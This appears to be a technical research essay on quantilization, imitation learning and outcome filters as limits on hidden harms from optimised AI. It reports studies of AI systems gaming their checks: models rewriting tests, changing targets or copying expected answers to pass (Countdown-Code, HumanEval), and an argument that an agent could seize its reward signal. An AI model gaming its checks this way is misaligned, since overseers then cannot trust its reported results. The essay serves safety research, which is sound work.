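| Video Pinball | In-game score | In-game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

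A trajectory is a record of one attempt at the task. Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper trajectories in about four hours, and the pinball games came from an existing dataset of people playing Atari games.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human trajectories by score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same filtering and imitation, except that the attempts come from the model instead of people. Carey compared the quantilizer with a network that imitated all the trajectories and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the score.

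The reinforcement learning agents exploited the score in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers indefinitely. Despite their high scores, their true performance was low, and the quantilizers beat them on it every time.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Human demonstrations therefore seem to have provided most of the protection against exploiting the score, and selecting among them clearly helped in only one task.

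The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, because trapping the ball can only lower performance. Yet the Video Pinball quantilizers did not even score consistently higher as q fell, so selecting better games did not reliably produce better players. Carey notes that the theory assumes access to the demonstrators' true distribution, whereas the experiments had only samples from it and a network that learned them imperfectly. Samples were very scarce at small q. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 trajectories for Hopper. These experiments are too small to show how well quantilization would work with plenty of data.

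### From people to an imitator

In practice, a quantilizer would sample from an imitator, not from the people themselves. The guarantee then depends on how often the imitator does harm, which could be more often than the demonstrators do.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a forum post, argues that a competent imitator of human decisions should learn something like the planning behind them, and that this planning may be unsafe. Cohen and Hutter discuss a related argument that an imitator might learn to achieve a goal optimally rather than as a person would, because the first is often a simpler idea. They reply that an imitator has to fit all of its data, and a model that acts like a person in most situations and optimally in a few is more complex than one that always acts like a person. Also, no person has ever acted optimally in the sense of first taking over the world to ensure success.

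Cohen and Hutter also consider the possibility that a planner inside the network imitates people during training only to avoid modification, and later pursues its own aims. During training, such a planner would only approve whatever the imitating part of the network produced, so they expect training to replace it with something simpler or more useful.

Their replies are fairly convincing about what an imitator would usually do, but weaker about what it might do once in a million times. Those rare cases matter a great deal when an optimiser searches for them. Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty or limit on the KL divergence from a base model, to keep the agent's behaviour close to something familiar. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how much protection this gives when the base model only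 imitates the people its designers trust.

Under KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, two distributions can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and the imitator presses it once in 100 times. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only about 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button.

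Ordinary training makes only the first of these divergences small, because the SFT loss barely rises when the imitator puts 1% of its probability on something people would never do.

Cohen and colleagues then show why an ideal imitator would keep such probability in reserve. Their imitator is Bayesian: it considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, gives shorter programs more initial weight, and updates the weights as it sees more actions. The argument goes as follows:

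1. Take a hypothesis that fits the demonstrator well. Now form a second hypothesis, on which the demonstrator behaves in the same way until some event happens for the first time, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
2. Until that event happens, both hypotheses make identical predictions. No amount of data can favour one over the other.
3. The second hypothesis needs a longer program. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to describe, the hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the first, or about one part in a million.
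4. When the event happens, an optimiser can start to follow the second hypothesis. This costs it at most about 20 bits of KL divergence in total. Once it has made the switch, the imitator comes to expect the new behaviour, and continuing costs almost nothing.

The KL divergence is small when both the event and the reward are simple to describe. "Maximise the total reward" is a short instruction, although the behaviour it leads to may be complicated. If the surest way to maximise reward is to take control of the reward signal away from people, a clever enough agent could do so within a modest KL limit, even if no demonstrator would.

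More demonstrations hardly help. As they accumulate, some simple events happen for the first time, so the simplest event that still hasn't happened is slightly more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in your second month of life with the simplest new event of the past month. They also mention that self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

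The theorem is less alarming for a moderate quantilizer than for a powerful optimiser. If the imitator has a one-in-a-million probability of choosing a dangerous plan, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses a whole plan at once follows it at most once in 100,000 times. The protection weakens quickly when the agent quantilizes each step separately. Over six steps with q = 0.1, the probability of a particular sequence can rise tenfold at each step, enough to make a one-in-a-million plan nearly certain.

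### A teacher that learned to stay silent

No real model considers every computable hypothesis, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. In a written conversation between a teacher and a student, the original model wrote the student's replies and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. After each reply, a separate program rated how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

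The researchers strictly limited the agent's total KL divergence from the original model to either 10 or 20 nats over each conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many fit into one conversation, and the agent made room for more by dropping the blank lines between turns. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence with moderate success.

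In both cases, the agent used most of its divergence limit in the first few turns. After several empty exchanges, the original model also predicted more of them, as in the last step of the theoretical argument. Lengthening the conversation under the same total limit lowered the average divergence per token but did not reduce the share of empty replies, which stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence rather than the amount per token.

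Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, also compared pairs of conversations. It chose the original model's teacher over the agent with 10 nats 84.7% of the time, and over the agent with 20 nats 88.7% of the time.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to selecting about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. This is their judgement about the training data, in which they did not count such conversations. Some of the silence might come from badly formatted text in that data.

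The experiment supports the claims that an imitator allows simple, non-humanlike behaviour and that an optimiser can find it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show the behaviour was simple because it maximised reward, which the theorem requires. It also tested much stronger selection than most quantilizer proposals involve, since a 0.1-quantilizer over whole conversations diverges from its base distribution by only about 2.3 nats.

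### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is an imitator that underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

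Suppose two models remain plausible. One gives three actions the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, never takes the third, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time.

If the set includes a correct model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so it gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrator. With a suitable setting, the correct model is very likely to remain in the set at all times.

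The same property would repair the quantilizer's guarantee. A quantilizer takes an action at most 1/q times as often as the imitator it samples from, and this imitator takes it no more often than the person does. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the person's, provided that it doesn't scale up the probabilities of actions to replace the probability reserved for asking questions.

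An imitator that always asked for help would be safe but useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero, without assuming, as earlier theory did, that the imitator can restart after a mistake. In their example, an imitator at an invented travel agency learns to choose restaurants for three clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients needed a restaurant in three out of eight steps, so it asked for help in about 4% of those steps.

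Nobody knows how to run this method at the scale of a modern language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible ones. They are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might share a blind spot. The method also requires a person to be available, possibly at an inconvenient time.

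In related theory, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies agents that can consult a mentor where some mistakes are permanent. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent believe that a very large negative reward is possible, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has become used to high rewards, it avoids novel schemes because it has a lot to lose.

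### The limit on capability

A γ that closely follows human behaviour also keeps an agent close to human ability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people imitated. A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a forum post about Cohen and colleagues' paper, objects that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another reply is that people can recognise a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept the limitation and hope for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

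An imitator may not even reach the level of its demonstrators. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does. If it learns to imitate a person filling in the grid, it will usually make a mistake, even if the person never does. If it fills each of 50 empty squares correctly with probability 0.9, it completes the puzzle about once in 200 attempts. A quantilizer then needs q to be near 1/200 to succeed reliably, which raises the ceiling on hidden cost 200-fold.

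### Prompting for a good and capable person

A language model trained on human text could make up for the shortage of demonstrations. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn proposes defining the base distribution γ as the actions a good human would take when attempting the task. To sample from it, a developer tells the model that it is a good person with a certain goal and has it continue the text with that person's plan.

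The model might continue the prompt as someone who wrongly thinks they are good, since such people write the same kinds of things as people who are good. Asking for an "extremely capable" person should give better plans, but it also makes serious accidents more likely. Jermyn gives the example of a biologist who invents a very beneficial technology that also happens to make pandemics easier to engineer.

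Drawing many samples and keeping the best adds to the danger. The highest-scoring plan may come from a biologist more capable than any alive today, or from a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. Cohen and Hutter partly answer the second concern by arguing that people who write stories about a superintelligent AI don't know how to take over the world, so an accurate imitation of their writing won't contain a plan that works. This argument is reassuring for a single sample, but less so when an agent searches many samples for the most effective one.

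Jermyn concludes that this approach could be about as safe as a human but not much more powerful than one. Any gain in power, whether from a more ambitious prompt or a smaller q, moves the agent away from the actions people normally take.

A prompt can move a model's output far from the base distribution of human writing. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) describes a prompted language model as a quantilizer whose q equals the probability that a person would write the prompt. If one human document in a billion would begin with a given prompt, using that prompt can make the text that follows up to a billion times as likely as it was in human writing overall. The fact that human writers do well on average then guarantees almost nothing about the model's answer.

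### Careless and successful demonstrators

Demonstrators may be careless, and each of their bad habits raises k. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), for example, tries to correct for this by treating a recorded action as an imperfect version of what the person intended. The robot may learn any action within a set distance of the recorded one, and training favours a simple policy that acts consistently in similar situations. If the distance is zero, the robot copies the person exactly. The corrected policy may do the task better, but it can also take actions that nobody demonstrated, which Carey's guarantee doesn't cover.

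Demonstrations are more trustworthy when the people who gave them were not competing on the score that the agent will use. Readers of *When to use quantilization* discussed teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. A school could quantilize by picking a teacher at random from those whose students score above some threshold. This works if teachers inflate scores by only a limited amount. But if every teacher teaches to the test as hard as possible, the school will pick a teacher who does the same.

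Developers can introduce a similar bias if they record only successful people. Suppose a firm builds γ from the trades of its most profitable tenth of traders. If the risky trades that threaten the market are concentrated in that group, the expected harm under γ could be ten times the average for all traders. A 0.1-quantilizer could then multiply that harm by ten again, to 100 times the average, even though every action in γ came from a person.

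## The case for a model's own filtered samples as the base distribution

A model trained to imitate people may rarely solve a hard problem, so a quantilizer built on it has to select very strongly to get useful results. The best argument for building γ from a model's own filtered samples is that a more capable model, one that solves the problem in two attempts out of five, needs much less selection. Even if each of that model's samples is more likely to do harm, the milder selection may give a lower upper bound on total harm.

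The argument depends on how strongly an outcome filter selects among the model's samples, especially when a developer applies it repeatedly, and on how often those samples are harmful before filtering.

### An outcome filter is a quantilizer

If passing outputs score 1, failing outputs score 0, and a share α of the model's samples on a prompt pass, then the top fraction α by score consists of exactly the passing samples. A quantilizer with q = α samples from that fraction in proportion to the model's own probabilities. A developer who keeps sampling from the model until an output passes draws from the same distribution.

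*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats such a filter as Bayesian conditioning, or updating a distribution on the fact that the output passed. Its example is a chatbot that must never swear but can otherwise behave as before.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) use a similar filter in *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, a method for learning from a fixed record of someone else's actions. They estimate the value of each recorded action and imitate only a top fraction. They consider this safe because training doesn't reward the new policy for departing from the recorded data, but that helps only if whoever produced the data behaved safely.

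The quantilizer's bound on hidden cost also applies to an outcome filter, with α in place of q. If C_M is the model's expected hidden cost on a prompt, the expected hidden cost of its passing samples is at most C_M/α. This extension to outcome filters and the worked figures based on it are derived from the definitions, not taken from published results.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's samples does hidden harm. If 40% of samples pass the filter (α = 0.4), filtering can multiply that rate by at most 1/α = 2.5, so at most one passing sample in 400 does harm. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the model, log₂(1/α), is 1.3 bits. If only one sample in 32 passes, the factor is 32, up to 3.2% of passing samples do harm, and the divergence is 5 bits.

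One pass in 32 attempts is also weak evidence about the true pass rate. At 95% confidence, that rate could be from below 0.1% to about 16%, so the factor could be as low as 6 or above 1,000.

### Hard problems and the cap on solutions

Unlike q, which the designer of a quantilizer chooses, α is determined by the difficulty of the problem. An average pass rate can therefore hide very strong selection on some prompts. Suppose the model solves each problem in the easy half of a training set in 25 of 32 attempts, and each problem in the hard half in one of 32. The average pass rate is about 0.4, but the factor 1/α is 1.3 on the easy problems and 32 on the hard ones.

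A cap on solutions per problem, such as Singh and colleagues' limit of ten, gives more weight to problems where the filter is most selective. The table shows the cap's effect in the example, assuming the model's samples are equally harmful on both kinds of problem.

| Solutions kept per problem | Share of the training set from hard problems (%) | Most that filtering can multiply the set's average hidden cost by |
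|---|---|---|
| All that pass | 4 | 2.5 |
| At most 10 | 9 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 50 | 16.6 |

The matched test on MATH used one solution per problem, as in the last row. A network that fitted every problem exactly would average 16.6 whatever the cap, because it would learn a separate filtered distribution for each problem. A real network uses the same weights for all problems, so problems with more solutions in the training set have more influence.

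A developer could keep the factor at 10 or below by dropping problems with pass rates under 0.1. This might lose little training value, since Singh and colleagues found the largest gains on MATH questions that the original model had solved 25–75% of the time, where the factor is between 1.3 and 4. However, their result doesn't establish which training problems caused those gains. In Zhou and colleagues' programming experiments, the benefit of extra attempts seemed to come from problems the model had not solved before, many of which the cutoff would remove.

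### Filtering more than once

Expert iteration filters the model's samples in every round, but only the first round changes the model's distribution if the filter is pass/fail, the prompts stay the same, and training fits the filtered samples exactly. After that round, the model produces only passing solutions, in the same relative proportions as before, so later filters accept all of them. With α = 0.4, the factor is 2.5 after one round and still 2.5 after ten.

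Best-of-n selection instead draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of the selected output. An output becomes almost n times as likely, the maximum increase, only if it is individually rare and ranks near the top. With n = 4, an output at the 90th percentile becomes about 2.9 times as likely, while one at the median becomes half as likely.

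Sessa and colleagues also point out that taking the best of n samples from a best-of-n distribution is equivalent to taking the best of n² from the original. If each round fits its target exactly, T rounds produce the best-of-nᵀ distribution. They use this by training a model towards a best-of-n version of itself, with small n, and then repeating from the improved model.

The table compares the two kinds of selection. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n selection, log n − (n − 1)/n, in nats.

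| Rounds | Pass/fail filter, α = 0.4: largest factor | Pass/fail filter: KL divergence (bits) | Best-of-4: largest factor | Best-of-4: KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 16 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 64 | 4.6 |

After one round, best-of-4 has the smaller KL divergence but the larger factor, so here too KL divergence is a poor guide to hidden drawbacks.

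Repeated rounds of mild selection can together come close to maximising the score. Suppose the top-scoring output does great harm and the original model produces it once in 10,000 samples. The new model produces it about 0.6% of the time after three rounds of best-of-4, 10% after five, and 81% after seven.

The growth depends on a score that can rank the outputs that pass. If best-of-n uses a pass/fail score and breaks ties at random, its factor can never exceed 1/α, no matter how many rounds are run. *Faster WIND* (2024) includes a related result for repeated best-of-n training, in which the top-ranked responses keep their original proportions to one another while all others become rarer.

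A trading firm applies a limited amount of selection if it keeps every profitable plan, but the selection has no such limit if the firm repeatedly keeps the most profitable of four plans.

### What fine-tuning does to the ceiling

These results assume exact fitting, which real training never achieves. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one. The ceiling of 1/α applies to the target distribution, and a network that has only approximately learned that distribution may exceed it.

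Falling short of the target is a problem only if training raises the probability of some passing solutions more than others, which it may do. If it raised them all by the same factor, but not far enough, the next filter would remove the remaining failures and the ceiling would still hold.

Suppose a model uses algebra in half of its passing solutions and trial and error in the other half, and each round of fine-tuning multiplies the odds of algebra by 1.5. After five rounds, 88% of the passing solutions use algebra. The filter doesn't correct this drift because it accepts both methods.

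Small changes in token probabilities also compound over a long text. If training makes each of the 500 tokens in a solution 5% more likely, the whole solution becomes about 40 billion times as likely. Exact filtering with α = 0.4 would have raised its probability by a factor of 2.5. Carey shows that the best worst-case guarantee for any strategy depends on the largest factor by which it raises any action's probability, so after ordinary fine-tuning the guarantee may be too weak to rule out harm, though the change may still be harmless.

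Generalisation to other prompts creates a further gap. Suppose the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training on easier problems raises that to one in ten. Filtering the new model's samples multiplies the total probability of passing solutions by only 10, but the result is 1,000 times their probability under the original model. A developer comparing the final model with the original must therefore use the original pass rate. Training also changes the model's behaviour on prompts where nobody applied a filter, and the argument gives no ceiling for that change.

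Removing duplicates can also break the limit. Suppose 90 of 100 attempts pass, and 89 of those use the same line of reasoning while one uses another. If a developer keeps one example of each, the rare line of reasoning goes from 1% of the samples to 50% of the training set, a 50-fold increase, although the limit 1/α is only about 1.1. Yuan and colleagues removed duplicates in roughly this way, by comparing the equations in each solution. Removing only word-for-word copies has a milder effect, because a model rarely writes a long solution twice in identical words.

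The simplest way to keep the guarantee is to leave the model unchanged and apply the filter whenever the system is used. At a pass rate of α, this takes an average of 1/α attempts per accepted output, or 2.5 attempts at α = 0.4 and 32 at α = 1/32. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. To avoid this computation, Sessa and colleagues train the selection into the model, which then needs only one sample per answer.

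Filtering during use also requires a way to check samples at that point. A developer may have tests for a new program, but nobody has the answer key to a new mathematics problem. For such problems, the developer can filter only during training and has to rely on how well the network learned from the filtered samples.

### Diversity over rounds of expert iteration

If the model fit its filtered samples exactly, the mix of passing solutions to each problem would stay the same from round to round. Two studies have measured how far real training departs from this.

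Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, ran expert iteration on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, they sampled 96 solutions from the model for each grade-school mathematics problem, removed wrong and duplicate solutions, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the rest. Models that had not first been fine-tuned on human solutions kept improving on test problems for up to about four rounds, although an exact fit to the filtered samples would have left nothing to gain on the training problems after the first round.

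Havrilla and colleagues measured diversity by comparing the full text of the solutions and the sequence of calculations in them. Both measures rose over the first two rounds. After that, the diversity of calculations levelled off or fell slightly, while the 13B model kept producing new wordings. The researchers interpret the later rounds as the start of overfitting, because accuracy rose only slightly while diversity suffered.

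Training on human solutions reduced diversity too. A 7B model produced 3.7 distinct correct solutions per training problem after two passes through the human data, and 2.9 after four. Over the same two extra passes, its chance of solving a test problem at least once in 96 attempts fell from 76% to 72%. Expert iteration starting from the four-pass model's samples raised that chance to 80%. By this measure, training on a model's own samples preserved variety better than repeated training on a fixed set of human solutions.

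In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch so they would know exactly what was in the training data. The data included mathematics solutions in three recognisable formats, two in different styles of Python code and one in ordinary language. They could then count how often a model used each format as they trained it further on GSM8K.

Under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the models quickly converged on one format. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, but within one pass through the training questions it was writing mostly in the second. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in the original training data, the model converged on the first format instead, even though its solutions in the second were more accurate at the start. The model's overall accuracy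 dropped. A model can therefore converge on a style for reasons other than accuracy.

Expert iteration caused only a mild shift between formats over three rounds. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because they started fine-tuning from the original model in each round, as Havrilla's and Singh's teams did. Expert iteration also improved accuracy less than PPO did. One model reached 60% on GSM8K with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

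This supports using expert iteration from a fixed starting model, rather than continuous reinforcement learning, to keep γ close to that model. However, neither study measured harm. Format is only one visible example of a feature that the reward ignores, and if the favoured format happened to come with a hidden harmful feature, that feature would become more common too.

### Comparing human and model samples

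Let C_H be the expected hidden cost of one sample from a human-based γ, and let q be the share of those samples that pass the same outcome filter. The ceiling after filtering is C_H/q for the human source and C_M/α for the model. The model has the lower ceiling when

C_M/C_H < α/q

If the model passes the check k times as often as the other source, it can be up to k times as harmful per sample before its filtered outputs become the more harmful ones. This comparison holds performance on the check equal, because filtering leaves only passing outputs from both sources.

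Suppose the human source has an expected hidden cost of 0.001 per sample and the model is ten times worse, at 0.01. The model passes 40% of the time. The result then depends on how often the human source passes:

| Human samples that pass | Human ceiling (C_H/q) | Model ceiling (C_M/α) | Lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.025 | Model |
| 1 in 25 | 0.025 | 0.025 | Equal |
| 1 in 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Human |

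The model is the better choice by this standard on problems that people rarely solve, but its higher success rate doesn't justify its higher cost per sample on problems that people solve fairly often.

The model's own samples also have a practical advantage when selection is strong, because a developer can keep drawing more of them, while filtering a fixed set of demonstrations leaves less data to learn from. Under a common assumption about how errors shrink with more data, one error term in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' analysis scales as the fraction kept to the power −1.5, so keeping 40% multiplies it by about 4 and keeping 10% by about 32. They think their analysis is often too pessimistic, but in a small simulation they also found that the best fraction depended on the amount of data. A model trained to imitate the demonstrations can also supply unlimited samples, but their quality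 depends on how well it learned from those demonstrations.

### Ceilings are not estimates

A source with a lower ceiling can still have a higher average cost. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, harmful samples pass the filter exactly as often as harmless ones. Filtering then leaves both average costs unchanged, at 0.001 for the human source and 0.01 for the model. The model's average cost is still ten times higher, although its ceiling is four times lower.

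Actual costs reach the ceilings when every harmful sample passes the filter. This is plausible if the harm helps produce the result, as when a trading plan makes its profit by crashing the market. A developer who expects harm to be unrelated to whether a sample passes should compare C_M with C_H and ignore the pass rates.

Either way, the developer needs to know C_M, which is hard to measure. If n independent samples contain no harm, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below about 3/n. (If the rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no harm in n samples would be about 5%.) So 3,000 clean samples support a rate below one in 1,000, and supporting a rate below one in a million would take 3 million. The limit for passing outputs is 1/α times as high, so with 3,000 clean samples it is one in 400 at α = 0.4, and about 3% at a pass rate of one in 32.

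Inspecting the passing outputs themselves is more efficient. If a sample of 3,000 is clean, the harm rate among passing outputs is below about one in 1,000, with no need to multiply by 1/α. On a problem with a pass rate of one in 32, though, collecting that sample takes about 96,000 attempts.

Both methods assume that real use resembles the test and that inspectors can recognise the harm, which by definition the outcome filter doesn't measure. They also limit how often harm occurs but not how bad it is, so a single event in a million samples could account for nearly all of C_M.

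C_H has the same statistical problem, but people's past actions had real consequences that others could observe. A plan a model writes in a test usually has no consequences, so inspectors have to predict what would have happened if the plan had been carried out.

### Which model produced the samples

A model's own samples can be close to human behaviour or far from it. A model that has only learned to predict human text is an imitator and has the weaknesses of one. Filtering its samples once gives a quantilizer whose base distribution is human behaviour as the model has learned it. In this case there is little difference between using human demonstrations and using the model's own samples, and some of the reasons for trusting people also apply to the model.

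Reinforcement learning weakens that connection. It has already selected heavily among the model's behaviours before anyone draws a sample for γ, and the pass rate afterwards doesn't measure how heavily. A model that now passes 90% of the time has a factor of only 1.1 relative to itself, but its behaviour may be far from the pretrained model's. We therefore need new evidence about its C_M, because we can infer little about it from the record of human behaviour.

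Havrilla and colleagues found that neither expert iteration nor PPO led their models much beyond the solutions they could already reach after pretraining or light fine-tuning. This is reassuring evidence that the models had not moved far, but it comes from short training runs on grade-school mathematics with two models from 2023.

Even a pretrained model doesn't always imitate people. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, other language models wrote all the solutions in the three formats. A developer who relies on the link to human behaviour therefore has to know where the pretraining data came from.

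### How much trust a better test score adds

A higher pass rate α lowers the ceiling C_M/α unless C_M rises by at least the same factor. Suppose further training raises α from 0.4 to 0.8. The ceiling halves if C_M stays the same, doesn't change if C_M doubles, and rises by 50% if C_M triples.

Fitting the filtered samples exactly can't by itself lower the ceiling in this way. It raises α from 0.4 to 1 on the training problems, but it can also raise C_M by a factor of 2.5, so the ceiling is the same as for the original model with a filter. The model has only learned to produce the solutions that the filter would have selected. To lower the ceiling, it must learn to solve problems in ways that are less harmful than its earlier passing solutions could have been, and a test score doesn't show whether it has learned this.

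A better test score is therefore a reason for trust only because it reduces the selection needed, and no further reduction is possible once every sample passes. In the example where people pass one time in five, the human ceiling is 0.005. A model with a hidden cost of 0.01 per sample would have a ceiling of 0.01, twice as high, even if it passed every time.

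## Whether an outcome filter removes bad behaviour

When a developer builds γ from a model's own samples, an outcome filter that discards failures could also discard misbehaviour, but how much depends on where the misbehaviour is. The filter can keep a sample in which the model gamed the check, because the failure counts as a success. It can also keep a sound answer that followed reasoning the developer would not want the model to repeat. In some experiments, models have even picked up traits from lists of numbers that show no visible sign of those traits.

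### Passing without solving the problem

A false pass is an output that the filter accepts even though it doesn't properly solve the problem, such as the attempt that reached seven marbles by adding four and three. False passes are common when a wrong attempt can easily end in the right answer. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 30 of 100 attempts, and 2% of the other 70 reach the right answer by luck. Then fewer than one in 20 accepted solutions has faulty reasoning. If the question instead has five options and the model guesses whenever its reasoning fails, 14 of the 70 pass, and nearly a third of the accepted solutions have faulty reasoning.

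STaR's hints gave the model the correct answer, which removes most of the outcome filter's protection because the model can then reach that answer through any argument. Singh and colleagues left such hints out of ReST-EM after seeing this happen, so ReST-EM has no training solutions for problems the model never solves unaided.

### A test that the model can rewrite

False passes are more serious when the model can tamper with the check. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures their effect with a small programming task based on the Countdown number puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 works. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and another holds the test. The model can edit both files, so it can fill in the blank honestly, change the target to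 something easier, or rewrite the test to accept anything.

The outcome filter checks only whether the test passes. The researchers also kept the original numbers, so they could calculate whether an expression solved the problem. They counted an output as reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the task) if it passed the test but did not solve the problem.

The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution, and about 1.2% of the accepted solutions were hacks. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on this set, then trained them by reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems, using the same test to determine the reward.

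When eight models went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack the test. Several of the others also learned to when they were first fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions. These models almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but some began within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking the test on 96% of the problems. Llama-3.1-8B, however, stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

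In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the training set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. All three small models they tested began hacking later with 5% than with the larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every share. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with 5% hacks, and at roughly 45–52% with the larger shares. The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number, since the 5% set contained only 100 hacks, while the original set contained nearly 190.

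The behaviour also spread to HumanEval. The researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest, then used another language model to find programs that copied the expected answers. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that copied answers rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after both stages of training, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These figures are approximate because the judging model agreed only moderately to substantially with human judges. Copying answers is different from rewriting a test, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than one exploit.

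The low rate of hacking before reinforcement learning is as important as the high rate after it, because it limits how often a quantilizer can hack. If a base model hacks 1.2% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer hacks at most 12% of the time, however well hacking scores. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. A developer who tested the models on the number task just after fine-tuning would have found little wrong, and could then have made them much worse by optimising against the same test.

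The 1.2% figure may also understate the proportion of hacks in filtered self-training data, because o4-mini passed almost every time, so the filter barely changed that proportion. If a weaker model solves a hard problem honestly in 2% of attempts and hacks the test in another 2%, half of the passing solutions are hacks. As with the misjudged sock folds, contamination is worst where honest successes are rare.

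Although o4-mini was a different model from those being trained, a model's own false passes can have similar effects. When researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo by expert iteration on tasks whose scoring it could exploit, its rate of reward hacking on other datasets rose 2.6-fold.

In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues used a better filter to remove every hack from the data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model honestly solved about 78% of the problems, more than under any other remedy they tried. Telling the model not to edit the tests also suppressed hacking, but the stricter version of this instruction reduced honest solutions to zero.

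Removing the hacks required an exact way to recognise them. That is easy with arithmetic, but in most practical work the developer uses an imperfect check because no exact one exists. Checking for known kinds of tampering takes less work. In this case, comparing the files before and after would catch every hack, and penalising tampering during reinforcement learning reduced hacking while honest performance improved.

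### Honest programs, suspicious reasoning

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that even a perfect check on the final answer may not be enough to remove bad behaviour. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had several tests, one of which was wrong. One problem was to find the smallest of three integers, but a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program that correctly finds the smallest number fails this test. To pass, a program has to special-case the test, for example by returning 20 for exactly those three numbers.

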